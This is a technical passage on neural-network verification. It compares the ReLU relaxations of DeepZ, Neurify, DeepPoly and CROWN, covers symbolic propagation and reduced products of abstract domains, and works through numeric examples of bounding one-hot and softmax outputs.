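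Minimising the area at one neuron does not guarantee the narrowest output, either. With slope 1, the remainder lies in [0, 1] and the output is x + 4y − s, with range [21, 26]. This range has width 5, slightly less than DeepZ's 5.2. Singh and colleagues note that one could instead minimise the volume of the whole zonotope, but they reject this because it takes too much computation. The verifier could also no longer treat each neuron separately.

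DeepZ adds one noise symbol for every unstable ReLU, and the time it takes to process each ReLU grows linearly with the number of symbols. A larger perturbation makes more ReLUs unstable, so it also increases DeepZ's running time. Li and colleagues' map also gains one symbol per unstable ReLU, so the free symbol has no clear storage advantage over DeepZ.

### Different lines above and below

A zonotope uses the same slope for the upper and the lower edge of the region. Verifiers that store separate upper and lower bounds don't have this restriction. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u] is a triangle with three sides:

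- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ h
- r ≤ λ·(h − l)

The upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), so it is the best linear upper bound. The lower boundary has a corner at h = 0, so a verifier that uses a single linear lower bound r ≥ α·h has to choose the slope α. Any α between 0 and 1 is sound, because α·h is at most 0 when h is negative and at most h when h is positive.

Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, sets α = λ. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose the output between the parallel lines λ·h and λ·(h − l). These are the edges of DeepZ's parallelogram, and on the example they give the same bounds:

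- o ≥ 2x + 3y − 0.6·(x − y) − 0.6 ≥ 21.2
- o ≤ 2x + 3y − 0.6·(x − y) ≤ 26.4

They say they use this slope because it minimises the greatest distance between the bounds and the true output. The lower line is furthest from the ReLU either at l, where the gap is −α·l, or at u, where it is (1 − α)·u. The larger gap is smallest when the two are equal, at α = λ. For h₂, the greatest error is 0.6, compared with 1.5 for ReluVal's constants.

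Neurify's bounds can stop matching DeepZ's at the next layer. Neurify stores each neuron's two bounds as expressions in the inputs and absorbs the remainder into their constants, so a remainder that two neurons share can no longer cancel. For p₁ + p₂, Neurify gives [42.4, 54.6], whereas DeepZ gives the exact range [43, 54] because ε cancels in the sum.

Wang and colleagues also kept ReluVal's search procedure and replaced only its ReLU rule with the parallel lines. With this change, ReluVal settled 15% more robustness questions on average on three networks for handwritten digits. They report an average 20-fold speedup over ReluVal on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but that comparison includes a new way of refining inconclusive results, so the speedup can't all be attributed to the relaxation.

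In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) choose the lower slope differently. Their verifier, DeepPoly, uses only α = 0 or α = 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. This area is u·(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l·(u − l)/2 for slope 1, so DeepPoly uses 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. The area changes linearly with α, so no slope between 0 and 1 can give a smaller area.

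Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but the number of bounds would grow exponentially. If a neuron in the next layer adds p such outputs with positive weights, it has 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, because each output has two.

DeepPoly stores each neuron's bounds in terms of earlier neurons, rather than rewriting them in terms of the inputs as it goes forward. It computes numeric bounds by back-substitution. Starting from the neuron being bounded, it replaces each earlier neuron with a linear bound, layer by layer, until only inputs remain. For a lower bound, it substitutes the lower bound of each neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of each neuron with a negative one. For an upper bound, it does the opposite.

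For h₂, u = 1.5 exceeds −l = 1, so DeepPoly takes slope 1 and stores h₂ ≤ a₂ ≤ 0.6·h₂ + 0.6. The coefficient of a₂ in the output is −1, so the lower bound on o uses the upper line:

o ≥ h₁ − (0.6·h₂ + 0.6) = 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.6 ≥ 5.6 + 16.2 − 0.6 = 21.2

The upper bound uses the lower line:

o ≤ h₁ − h₂ = x + 4y ≤ 6 + 20 = 26

The result is [21.2, 26], and its upper bound is exact. For p₁ + p₂, DeepPoly adds the coefficients of a₂ before substituting for a₂. They sum to zero, so DeepPoly also gets the exact range.

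*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which also bounds each ReLU between the upper line λ·(h − l) and a lower line of chosen slope, then substitutes backwards. CROWN can handle other activation functions too.

### The sign of the output or its relation to the input

On the output of the example network, DeepZ is better than the free symbol at both ends. On a₂ itself, the order reverses. The free symbol has the exact range, [0, 1.5]. DeepZ's expression is 0.6·h₂ + 0.3 + 0.3·ε, and its bounds are

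- lower: −0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6
- upper: 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5

DeepZ allows a ReLU to return −0.6. With slope 1, DeepPoly allows −1, because the lower line is h₂ itself. Singh and colleagues explain in the DeepPoly paper that they cannot store 0 as the neuron's lower bound, since their domain requires the stored interval to contain every value the two lines allow.

This happens because the remainder s in r = t·h + s can be 0, so the lowest value the expression allows is t·l. Only t = 0 makes this value 0, but it also removes h from the expression. A verifier that uses a single expression of this form therefore has to give up either the fact that the output is nonnegative or the output's correlation with the input.

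Losing the sign can cause further losses in later layers. Suppose the next layer contains a neuron a₂ + 0.5, followed by a ReLU. The free symbol gives the neuron the range [0.5, 2], so the ReLU is active and keeps the neuron's expression. DeepZ gives [−0.1, 2] and DeepPoly gives [−0.5, 2], so both treat this stable ReLU as unstable and introduce a second relaxation.

Losing the correlation between a ReLU's input and output loosens the bounds most when a later neuron subtracts the input from the output, as a residual block can do. The difference a₂ − h₂ is 0 when h₂ is positive and −h₂ otherwise, so its true range is [0, 1].

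- The free symbol gives s − x + y, with range [−1.5, 2.5].
- DeepZ gives −0.4·h₂ + 0.3 + 0.3·ε, with range [−0.6, 1].
- DeepPoly gives a lower bound of h₂ − h₂ = 0 and an upper bound of 0.6 − 0.4·h₂ ≤ 1, which is exact.

For a later expression c·h + r, the free symbol gives an interval of width |c|·(u − l) + u, and DeepZ's rule gives one of width |c + λ|·(u − l) − λ·l. DeepZ's interval is therefore narrower exactly when c < −μ/(u − l). For h₂, this threshold is −0.3/2.5 = −0.12, so subtracting even a small multiple of h₂ is enough. If c is zero or positive, the free symbol's interval is always narrower by −λ·l, which is 0.6 here.

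The outputs a₁ − a₂ and a₁ + a₂ show both effects in one network. In a₁ = 2x + 3y, x has more influence than y, and it also raises h₂. Subtracting a₂ therefore cancels part of x's influence, and adding a₂ reinforces it.

| What the verifier keeps for a₂ | a₂ | a₁ − a₂ | a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free symbol in [0, 1.5] | [0, 1.5] | [20, 27] | [21.5, 28.5] |
| DeepZ or Neurify | [−0.6, 1.5] | [21.2, 26.4] | [21.2, 28.2] |
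| Upper line, lower slope 1 (DeepPoly's choice) | [−1, 1.5] | [21.2, 26] | [21, 28.2] |
| Upper line, lower slope 0 | [0, 1.5] | [21.2, 27] | [21.5, 28.2] |
| Exact range | [0, 1.5] | [21.5, 26] | [21.5, 28] |

For a₁ + a₂, the free symbol gives a better lower bound than DeepZ but a worse upper bound. DeepPoly's lower bound of 21 is worse than both of their lower bounds. In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues report that DeepPoly was more precise than DeepZ on the networks they tested, but this sum shows that better precision isn't guaranteed for every neuron.

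The upper line with lower slope 0 is at least as good as the free symbol in every column. This always holds when h is an exact expression in the inputs, because the region between 0 and λ·(h − l) lies inside the rectangle between 0 and u. A verifier that stores two bounds per neuron can therefore keep the sign while losing less precision than it would with the free symbol. Running two rules side by side can also keep both facts.

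### Choosing the slope by optimisation

DeepPoly picks slope 1 for a₂ from l and u alone. The table shows that this is right for a₁ − a₂ and wrong for a₁ + a₂. With a general slope α, the bounds that depend on it are

- a₁ − a₂ ≤ (2 − α)·x + (3 + α)·y ≤ 27 − α
- a₁ + a₂ ≥ (2 + α)·x + (3 − α)·y ≥ 21.5 − 0.5·α

The upper bound on the difference is tightest at α = 1 and the lower bound on the sum is tightest at α = 0, so a rule that sets α from l and u alone cannot give the best value for both.

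Sometimes the best slope lies strictly between 0 and 1. The expression a₂ − 0.5·h₂ equals half the absolute value of h₂, so its minimum is 0. The verifier's lower bound is the minimum of (α − 0.5)·h₂ over [−1, 1.5], which is −0.75 for α = 0, −0.5 for α = 1, −0.1 for DeepZ's slope of 0.6, and 0 for α = 0.5.

When a network is too large for the best slopes to be worked out by hand, the verifier can search for them. α-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, treats the lower slope of every unstable ReLU as an adjustable number. It computes a bound by back-substitution, differentiates the bound with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest endpoint. For the upper bound 27 − α, the derivative is −1, so every step increases α until it reaches 1.

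This optimisation cannot make the proof unsound, because every slope in [0, 1] gives a valid lower bound. Singh and colleagues prove this in the DeepPoly paper, although their verifier uses only slopes 0 and 1. The search can therefore stop after any number of steps and return the best bound it has found. Each step requires another round of back-substitution, and different output bounds may need different slopes.

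Optimising the slope α does not improve the lower bound on a₁ − a₂, which stays at 21.2 because it uses the upper line, and that line does not depend on α. The minimum occurs at (4, 4.5), where h₂ is −0.5. The true a₂ is 0 there, but the upper line allows 0.6·(−0.5) + 0.6 = 0.3. The full triangle relaxation also contains the point (h₂, a₂) = (−0.5, 0.3), so no relaxation of this neuron that is convex in h₂ and a₂ can give a lower bound above 21.2. To reach 21.5, the verifier has to split on the sign of h₂.

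### What current verifiers use

Verifiers from 2026 mostly keep separate upper and lower lines. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, call DeepPoly "one of the most widely used DNN certifiers" and compare their implementation of it with those in auto_LiRPA, GPUPoly and IVAN. Gagandeep Singh, a co-author, is also the first author of the DeepPoly paper, so the description of DeepPoly as widely used is not a neutral judgement. Luna and the verifier for joint source-channel coding, both from the previous section, are further evidence that separate lines are the usual choice.

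Zonotopes are also still used, and the same 2026 comparison includes DeepZ. The free symbol appears more often as one option among several. Libra, a tool that checks whether a classifier's decisions depend on sensitive attributes such as gender, offers it alongside DeepPoly's and Neurify's rules (Mazzucato and Urban, 2021, *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*).

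### A rule for choosing

In a verifier that runs forwards and stores one expression per neuron, compare u with −l.

When u ≤ −l, the free symbol is the better choice. Its width, u, is at most twice that of DeepZ's remainder, and it keeps the neuron's output nonnegative. For example, with l = −10 and u = 0.1, the free symbol has width 0.1 and DeepZ's remainder has width 0.099, so using a slope barely reduces the width and makes the neuron's lower bound negative.

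DeepZ's slope is the better choice when u > −l. For example, with l = −0.1 and u = 10, the ReLU is almost always active. The free symbol has width 10, while DeepZ's remainder again has width 0.099. The neuron h₂ also has u > −l, but by a smaller margin.

This comparison is only a heuristic because it ignores how later layers use the neuron. When one output matters most, the verifier can compute its interval under both rules and keep the narrower one. If a later ReLU is stable only when the verifier retains the fact that the neuron's output is nonnegative, as with a₂ + 0.5, the free symbol may be better even when u is large.

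A verifier that stores two lines and substitutes backwards should always use λ·(h − l) as the upper line and start with DeepPoly's choice for the lower one. If this proves that a margin is positive, a tighter bound on that margin is unnecessary. The verifier should optimise the slopes of the lower lines only for the margins that remain unproved, separately for each, and split on the sign of a neuron if that also fails.

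## Combining the recorded equalities with a numeric domain

A verifier can carry a neuron's expression through a ReLU only after the numeric domain's bounds have shown that the ReLU is stable. The equalities in the symbolic map, in turn, tighten the domain's bounds, and tighter bounds can show that ReLUs in later layers are stable too.

### The order of operations in a layer

Li and colleagues finish each layer before they start the next. Within a layer, the verifier takes these steps:

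1. Substitute from the map into each neuron's affine expression and collect terms, so that only free symbols remain.
2. Give the result to the numeric domain and read off the neuron's bounds.
3. Use the bounds to classify the neuron's ReLU as active, inactive or unstable.
4. If the ReLU is active, keep the expression in the map and add the equality to the domain by a meet. If it is inactive, record 0. If it is unstable, introduce a free symbol and let the domain apply its own ReLU rule.

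At the output layer, the verifier evaluates the expressions and checks the property.

The effect of the meet depends on the domain. Box cannot store an equality such as z = 2·x₁, so the meet can only shrink intervals. If Box has [−1, 3] for z and [0, 1] for x₁, the meet reduces the interval for z to [0, 2]. A zonotope can keep the equality by writing z in terms of the noise symbol of x₁.

The verifier has to substitute before it classifies the ReLU. Li and colleagues' prose describes the meet only for neurons already known to be active, which could suggest the opposite order, but their assignment rule always gives the domain the substituted expression. To see what the wrong order costs, let x₁ and x₂ range over [0, 1] and put a ReLU after each of these neurons:

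- y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1
- z₁ = y₁ + y₂ − 1 and z₂ = y₁ − y₂ + 1
- g = z₁ − z₂ + 2

All five ReLUs are active. Substitution gives z₁ = 2·x₁ and z₂ = 2·x₂, both in [0, 2], and then g = 2·x₁ − 2·x₂ + 2, in [0, 4]. A program that bounds z₁ and z₂ from the intervals for y₁ and y₂ gets [−1, 3] for each. It classifies both ReLUs as unstable, never uses the equations for z₁ and z₂, and replaces the ReLUs' outputs with symbols in [0, 3]. The resulting interval for g is [−1, 5], so the program also misclassifies g's ReLU, in the next layer, as unstable.

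### When a zonotope adds nothing to the map

SymZono is symbolic propagation run on top of zonotopes instead of Box. Li and colleagues prove three results about the two combinations:

- On a fully connected ReLU network with a box of inputs, SymBox is at least as precise as their zonotope domain without the map.
- On the same networks and inputs, SymBox and SymZono give the same bounds.
- With max pooling, SymZono can give tighter bounds than SymBox.

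The proof of the first result goes through the ReLUs in order, assuming that SymBox has been at least as precise as the zonotope so far. If SymBox cannot determine the sign of a ReLU's input, the zonotope cannot either. Both then replace the output with an interval from 0 to their upper bound on the input, and SymBox's bound is no larger. If SymBox proves the ReLU stable, it keeps an exact expression, which the zonotope can at best match. In both cases, SymBox remains at least as precise after the ReLU.

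With the ReLU rule assumed in this proof, the zonotope should always match SymBox. If a zonotope gives each input its own noise symbol, leaves active ReLUs unchanged, and gives each unstable ReLU a new symbol over [0, u], it stores the same expressions as the symbolic map under different names, so its bounds are the same. Yet Li and colleagues measured much looser bounds for zonotopes alone than for SymBox, probably because they built each ReLU from the general-purpose meets and joins of existing zonotope libraries. After a split on one neuron's sign, the two branches may describe other neurons by different expressions, and the join has to cover both. The symbolic map keeps those neurons' equations because both branches inherit the same entries.

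The second result holds because every bound comes from an expression in free symbols, so a zonotope could improve on SymBox only by relating those symbols to each other. It has no such relations here, because the free symbols are either inputs, which vary independently in a box, or outputs of unstable ReLUs, to which the assumed rule gives new noise symbols. Li and colleagues therefore recommend SymBox for these networks, since SymZono takes more time to compute the same bounds.

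Neither result applies to DeepZ, because both proofs rely on a ReLU rule that drops the link between an unstable ReLU's input and output. DeepZ keeps part of that link, which is why it gave a tighter output range than SymBox in the previous section. A symbolic map run on top of DeepZ would also differ from SymBox.

SymBox can also lose precision when the input region is not a box. Suppose the region is the diamond x₁ = 2 + ε₁ + ε₂, x₂ = 2 + ε₁ − ε₂, with both noise symbols in [−1, 1]. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 4 + 2·ε₁ and ranges over [2, 6], but SymBox starts from the enclosing box [0, 4] × [0, 4] and gets [0, 8]. For regions of this kind, the verifier can easily avoid the loss by making ε₁ and ε₂ the free symbols and treating x₁ and x₂ as the first affine layer, so that the input region is a box again.

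### Max pooling

Li and colleagues handle max pooling much as they handle a ReLU. If one neuron's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, that neuron is always the largest, and the pooled output is set to its expression. Otherwise the output becomes a free symbol. Its lower bound is the largest of the neurons' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the largest of their upper bounds.

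They prove the third result with the same pair of expressions, now computed by an affine layer from inputs ε₁ and ε₂:

- x₁ = 2 + ε₁ + ε₂
- x₂ = 2 + ε₁ − ε₂

The larger of the two neurons is 2 + ε₁ + |ε₂|, which ranges from 1 (at ε₁ = −1, ε₂ = 0) to 4 (at ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = ±1). SymBox has the exact interval [0, 4] for each neuron, and neither neuron is always the larger, so it gives the pooled output the interval [0, 4].

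SymZono gets the exact range, [1, 4], by splitting on which neuron is larger. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, subtracting the expression for x₂ from the one for x₁ gives 2·ε₂ ≥ 0, so ε₂ lies in [0, 1]. The output there is 2 + ε₁ + ε₂, with range [1, 4]. The other case is symmetric, so the join of the two intervals is also [1, 4].

SymBox misses this because its rule for conditions passes x₁ ≥ x₂ to Box without substituting. Given only [0, 4] for each neuron, Box cannot tighten either interval. If the program substitutes first, Box receives 2·ε₂ ≥ 0, cuts ε₂ to [0, 1] and also arrives at [1, 4]. Zonotopes therefore do better in this example because of SymBox's rule for conditions, which could be changed. Substituting first would help less when the difference between two neurons contains many symbols, because a condition on the whole sum may not narrow the interval of any one symbol.

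Another remedy takes less computation: a maximum is never less than the average of its arguments. Here the average is 2 + ε₁, which is at least 1, so evaluating one more expression raises the lower bound from 0 to 1.

The test for whether one neuron is always the maximum can also miss cases when it compares intervals. Suppose the two pooled neurons are x + 4y and 5y, with x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4]. Their ranges, [16, 22] and [15, 20], overlap, so the rule introduces a free symbol. But their difference, x − y, lies in [0, 3], so x + 4y is always at least as large as 5y and the output can keep the expression x + 4y. The program should therefore bound the difference as if it were another neuron.

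A verifier that has only a ReLU rule can rewrite the maximum as max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the pair above, the ReLU's input is 2·ε₂, which lies in [−2, 2]. Replacing the ReLU with a free symbol in [0, 2] gives the sum the range [0, 6], which is wider than the pooling rule's range. DeepZ's rule replaces the ReLU with ε₂ + 0.5 + 0.5·ε₃. The ε₂ terms cancel, and the sum becomes 2.5 + ε₁ + 0.5·ε₃, whose range is exactly [1, 4].

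### Running two domains that exchange bounds

SymBox keeps the fact that a ReLU's output is nonnegative, and DeepZ keeps part of the relation between that output and the ReLU's input. A verifier can run both and intersect their results, but it gains more precision if each analysis can use the other's results while running. In static analysis, the simple intersection is called a direct product, and the version in which the analyses exchange results is called a reduced product.

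Kalita, Reps and Roy (2024), in *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers for Reduced-Product Domains*, illustrate the difference between direct and reduced products with two deliberately weak integer domains, one storing intervals with odd ends and the other intervals with even ends. The number 5 is [5, 5] in the odd domain and [4, 6] in the even one. The direct product adds 1 in each domain separately, giving [5, 7] and [4, 8], which leaves 5, 6 and 7 as possible values. In the reduced product, the even domain can use the odd domain's [5, 5] to get [6, 6], which leaves only the correct value. The direct product loses more precision with each step. After adding 1 three times to the values 2 to 5, it allows ten values, while the reduced product allows only the four correct ones.

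An ideal reduction would shrink each domain's shape to the smallest one that still contains the intersection. Computing this can take a lot of computation, and Mazzucato and Urban use a weaker reduction in Libra. Its domains exchange only concrete bounds, which are the lower and upper numbers for each neuron. When relaxing a ReLU, each domain can then use the tightest interval that any of them has found. A new domain can be added to a product as long as it can share its bounds. The products in Mazzucato and Urban's released tool include DeepPoly with Li and colleagues' symbolic domain, and those two combined with Neurify.

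A second layer on the example network shows the exchange at work. Let x range over [4, 6] and y over [4.5, 5], so that h₂ = x − y is unstable and a₂ is its ReLU output. The new neurons are

- q = a₂ + 0.5
- a₃ = ReLU(q)
- t = 2x + 3y − a₃

As the previous section showed, SymBox proves that q's ReLU is active, while DeepZ and DeepPoly apply a second relaxation.

| Method | Range used for q | Range of t |
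|---|---|---|
| SymBox alone | [0.5, 2] | [19.5, 26.5] |
| DeepZ alone | [−0.1, 2] | [20.64, 25.95] |
| DeepPoly alone | [−0.5, 2] | [20.46, 25.5] |
| DeepZ, given q ≥ 0.5 | [0.5, 2] | [20.7, 25.9] |
| DeepPoly, given q ≥ 0.5 | [0.5, 2] | [20.7, 25.5] |
| Exact | [0.5, 2] | [21, 25.5] |

DeepZ's expression for q is 0.6·(x − y) + 0.8 + 0.3·ε. On its own, DeepZ multiplies this by a slope of 2/2.1 ≈ 0.952 and adds a remainder between 0 and 0.095. Once SymBox has supplied q ≥ 0.5, DeepZ can set a₃ = q, and the output becomes

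t = 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.8 − 0.3·ε

- lower: 5.6 + 16.2 − 0.8 − 0.3 = 20.7
- upper: 8.4 + 18 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 25.9

The improvement depends on DeepZ receiving the bound at q before it applies the ReLU. Intersecting only the two final intervals would gain nothing, because DeepZ's interval for t already lies inside SymBox's. The improvement is only about 0.05 at each end, since DeepZ's interval for q reached just 0.1 below zero. DeepPoly gains more, and its lower bound rises from 20.46 to 20.7. The reduced product of SymBox and DeepPoly can therefore prove t ≥ 20.5, which neither can prove alone.

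SymBox can also use bounds from DeepZ. Let v = a₂ − h₂ + 1, whose true range is [1, 2]. SymBox writes v as s − x + y + 1, where s is the free symbol for a₂, and gets [−0.5, 3.5]. DeepZ gets [0.4, 2], which proves that v's ReLU is active, so SymBox can keep the same expression for ReLU(v). If a later neuron computes ReLU(v) + h₂, the inputs x and y cancel and leave s + 1, with the exact range [1, 2.5]. Alone, SymBox gives [−1, 5] and DeepZ gives [0.4, 2.5], so the product is tighter here than the intersection of their separate results.

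Passing a bound from one domain to the other is useful even when the ReLU stays unstable. For the ReLU input a₂ − 0.5, DeepZ computes the range [−1.1, 1], while SymBox computes the exact range, [−0.5, 1]. Using SymBox's lower bound in DeepZ's relaxation reduces the width of the remainder from 0.52 to 0.33.

DeepZ can soundly store a bound that is tighter than the range of its own expression. After the exchange, its expression for q still takes values down to −0.1, although the stored lower bound is 0.5. This is sound because the expression and the bound both hold for every value that q can reach, and a sound transformer only has to cover the values that satisfy all the stored facts at once. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) specifies verifiers in this way. Each neuron carries two numeric bounds and two linear bounds, each with its own condition that the neuron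 must satisfy. One of the paper's verifiers also includes a zonotope expression.

Substitution can discard a bound received from another domain. Suppose SymBox receives from DeepPoly the interval [21.2, 26] for the output o = a₁ − a₂, and a later neuron computes 2·o. SymBox replaces o with 2x + 3y − s, evaluates 4x + 6y − 2s, and returns [40, 54]. Doubling the received interval gives the tighter [42.4, 52]. To avoid this loss, the program can evaluate each assignment both before and after substitution and intersect the two intervals.

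Exchanging only numeric bounds also leaves SymBox's expressions unchanged. If SymBox could substitute DeepPoly's upper bound, a₂ ≤ 0.6·(x − y) + 0.6, for s, its lower bound on o would rise from 20 to 21.2. Mazzucato and Urban leave exchanging symbolic bounds to future work. Even with only numeric exchange, their three-domain product was more precise than any single domain in their tests, and they recommend reduced products for robustness verification too.

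### Inputs that sum to 1

Some useful equalities come from how the inputs are encoded rather than from the affine layers or ReLUs. Tabular data often contains categorical attributes, such as a person's occupation. These are usually one-hot encoded, which means that each category gets its own input, and exactly one input in the group is 1 while the others are 0. Libra's front end adds the constraints that each of these inputs is 0 or 1 and that each group sums to 1 to its description of the input region.

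Take three such inputs c₁, c₂, c₃ and a neuron n = 3·c₁ + 3·c₂ + 2·c₃. Its only possible values are 3 and 2. Box treats the inputs as independent and gives [0, 8]. The verifier can instead record one input as a constrained variable before the analysis starts, but the result depends on which one it chooses:

- c₃ ↦ 1 − c₁ − c₂ gives n = 2 + c₁ + c₂, in [2, 4].
- c₁ ↦ 1 − c₂ − c₃ gives n = 3 − c₃, in [2, 3].

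The first choice is looser because SymBox no longer enforces c₃ ≥ 0. It allows c₁ = c₂ = 1, which would make c₃ = −1. For a weighted sum, eliminating the input with the smallest weight always gives the exact lower bound, and eliminating the one with the largest weight always gives the exact upper bound.

It is simpler to keep all the symbols. A weighted sum over a one-hot group ranges from the group's smallest weight to its largest. After collecting terms so that each input in the group has a single weight, the verifier can add the smallest weight to the lower bound from the remaining symbols and the largest to the upper bound. This gives exact bounds for any affine function of the inputs, even though the allowed inputs no longer form a box.

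### Softmax outputs that sum to 1

Softmax turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) that sum to 1. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use these numbers as weights for averaging other quantities. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a tool that extends zonotope verification to these networks and includes abstract transformers for softmax and for products of two neurons.

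Bounding each softmax output separately can give very loose bounds. Suppose a softmax has two outputs, a₁ and a₂, each in [0.3, 0.7], and a later neuron computes the weighted average 10·a₁ + 11·a₂. The outputs sum to 1, so the result must lie between 10 and 11, but Box gives [6.3, 14.7]. Substituting the symbolic map's entry a₂ ↦ 1 − a₁ reduces the expression to 11 − a₁, whose range is [10.3, 10.7].

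Li and colleagues' procedure has no rule for this, because its conditions never change the map. A program has to add the entry as soon as it has bounded the softmax outputs. If it waits until other expressions contain a₂, it must substitute for a₂ in all of them, or the map will contain constrained variables.

With more than two outputs, removing one can lose its bounds, as in the one-hot example. *STR-Cert* (2024), which verifies text-recognition networks, uses this kind of elimination to refine linear bounds on softmax, and notes that earlier bounds of that type ignored the sum. Let output i have the interval [lᵢ, uᵢ]. *STR-Cert* drops the interval of one output k and computes that output as 1 minus the others. Nothing is lost if the other intervals already imply the one it dropped:

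1 − Σ(i ≠ k) lᵢ ≤ uₖ and 1 − Σ(i ≠ k) uᵢ ≥ lₖ

Let L be the sum of all the lower bounds and U the sum of all the upper bounds. These conditions can then be rearranged as 1 − L ≤ uₖ − lₖ and U − 1 ≤ uₖ − lₖ. Only the right-hand sides depend on k, and both equal the width of the dropped output's interval, so the best output to drop is the one with the widest interval.

For example, let three outputs have the intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.3] and [0.3, 0.8]. The third is the widest, at 0.5, and 1 − L and U − 1 are both 0.4, so the conditions hold. Computing the third output from the other two tightens its interval to [0.4, 0.7].

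A zonotope can keep the equality without eliminating anything. A constrained zonotope adds linear equations A·ε = b between its noise symbols. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, bound a neuron c + G·ε in such a shape by choosing a multiplier Λ for each equation:

c + G·ε ≥ c + Λ·b − ‖G − Λ·A‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The formula follows from subtracting Λ·(A·ε − b), which is zero, from the neuron and letting each noise symbol take its worst-case value. Every choice of Λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for a good Λ and stop at any time, as α-CROWN does with its slopes.

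For the two-output softmax, write a₁ = 0.5 + 0.2·ε₁ and a₂ = 0.5 + 0.2·ε₂. The sum is 1 when ε₁ + ε₂ = 0. The average 10·a₁ + 11·a₂ is then 10.5 + 2·ε₁ + 2.2·ε₂, and its lower bound is

10.5 − |2 − Λ| − |2.2 − Λ|

At Λ = 0 this is 6.3, the value without the equation. Any Λ from 2 to 2.2 gives 10.3, which is exact. Substituting ε₂ = −ε₁ gives the same result. According to Winninger and colleagues, the equations and the ranges of the other symbols must already keep the removed symbol within [−1, 1] for such a substitution to be exact. This is the condition in *STR-Cert* applied to noise symbols.

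Good multipliers are hard to find at scale. Winninger and colleagues report that, with around 1,000 noise symbols, large multipliers can make the bounds much looser, so they recommend very small optimisation steps. Their shapes can represent a ReLU exactly because some noise symbols can only be −1 or 1, but computing exact bounds then takes exponential time. They say their faster bounds may be too loose, and that verifying large language models this way needs further work.

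The sum-to-one equality also does little to tighten the bounds on some of the margins that a verifier needs. With two outputs, a₁ is largest when a₂ is smallest, so intervals already give the exact range of a₁ − a₂. With three outputs, two of them may rise and fall together. For example, if a₁ is always 1.5 times a₂ and a₃ ranges over [0.05, 0.4], then a₁ lies in [0.36, 0.57] and a₂ in [0.24, 0.38]. Intervals put the margin a₁ − a₂ in [−0.02, 0.33], although its true range is [0.12, 0.19]. Adding a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 does not help, because a₁ = 0.36, a₂ = 0.38, a₃ = 0.26 satisfies the equation and all three intervals, and its margin is −0.02.

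The missing fact is how the outputs depend on the same scores. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps more of it by building every softmax output from shared symbols, which may also appear in products and powers. For three scores, let d₁ and d₂ be the other two scores minus the score of output i. The method computes

aᵢ = σ(−(d₁ + softplus(d₂ − d₁)))

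where σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)) and softplus(v) = log(1 + exp(v)). Both functions take a single argument, so the method can enclose each of them with a polynomial and a bounded error. The margin a₁ − aⱼ is then an expression in the same symbols, and their shared terms can cancel. The paper states that softmax had no sound treatment of this kind in the literature, which overlooks DeepT's softmax transformer from 2021.

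When softmax is the last layer of a classifier, the verifier can avoid the problem. Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so the verifier only needs to prove that the correct class has the highest score before softmax. The margins between these scores are affine in the previous layer.

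## Keeping linear relations among several unstable neurons

Symbolic propagation assigns each unstable ReLU a free symbol that ranges over its own interval independently of the others. But two unstable ReLUs often depend on the same inputs and cannot both reach their largest values at once, so treating their symbols as independent loses precision. A verifier can recover some of it by storing linear inequalities that relate the symbols to each other and to the inputs.

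### Three bounds on one sum

Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and let

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and r₁ = ReLU(h₁)
- h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and r₂ = ReLU(h₂)

Both h₁ and h₂ range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable. The verifier needs an upper bound on r₁ + r₂.

With free symbols, each output has the interval [0, 2], so the bound is 4.

The triangle relaxation improves on this. For l = −2 and u = 2, its upper side is r ≤ 0.5·h + 1, and adding the two upper sides gives

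r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.5·(h₁ + h₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

DeepZ, Neurify and DeepPoly use the same upper line, so they also give 3. No convex relaxation that relates each output only to its own input can give a tighter bound. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, h₁ and h₂ both equal 1. The point (h, r) = (1, 1.5) lies on the segment from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), whose endpoints are both on the ReLU graph, so every convex region that contains the graph allows r₁ = r₂ = 1.5.

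The true maximum of r₁ + r₂ is 2. The sum is the largest of 0, h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₁ + h₂ = 2·x₁. None of these exceeds 2, and the sum equals 2 at the input (1, 0).

Suppose the margin in a robustness proof is 2.5 − r₁ − r₂. The margin never falls below 0.5, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 and free symbols give −1.5. Both bounds are negative, so both proofs fail.

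### The convex relaxation barrier

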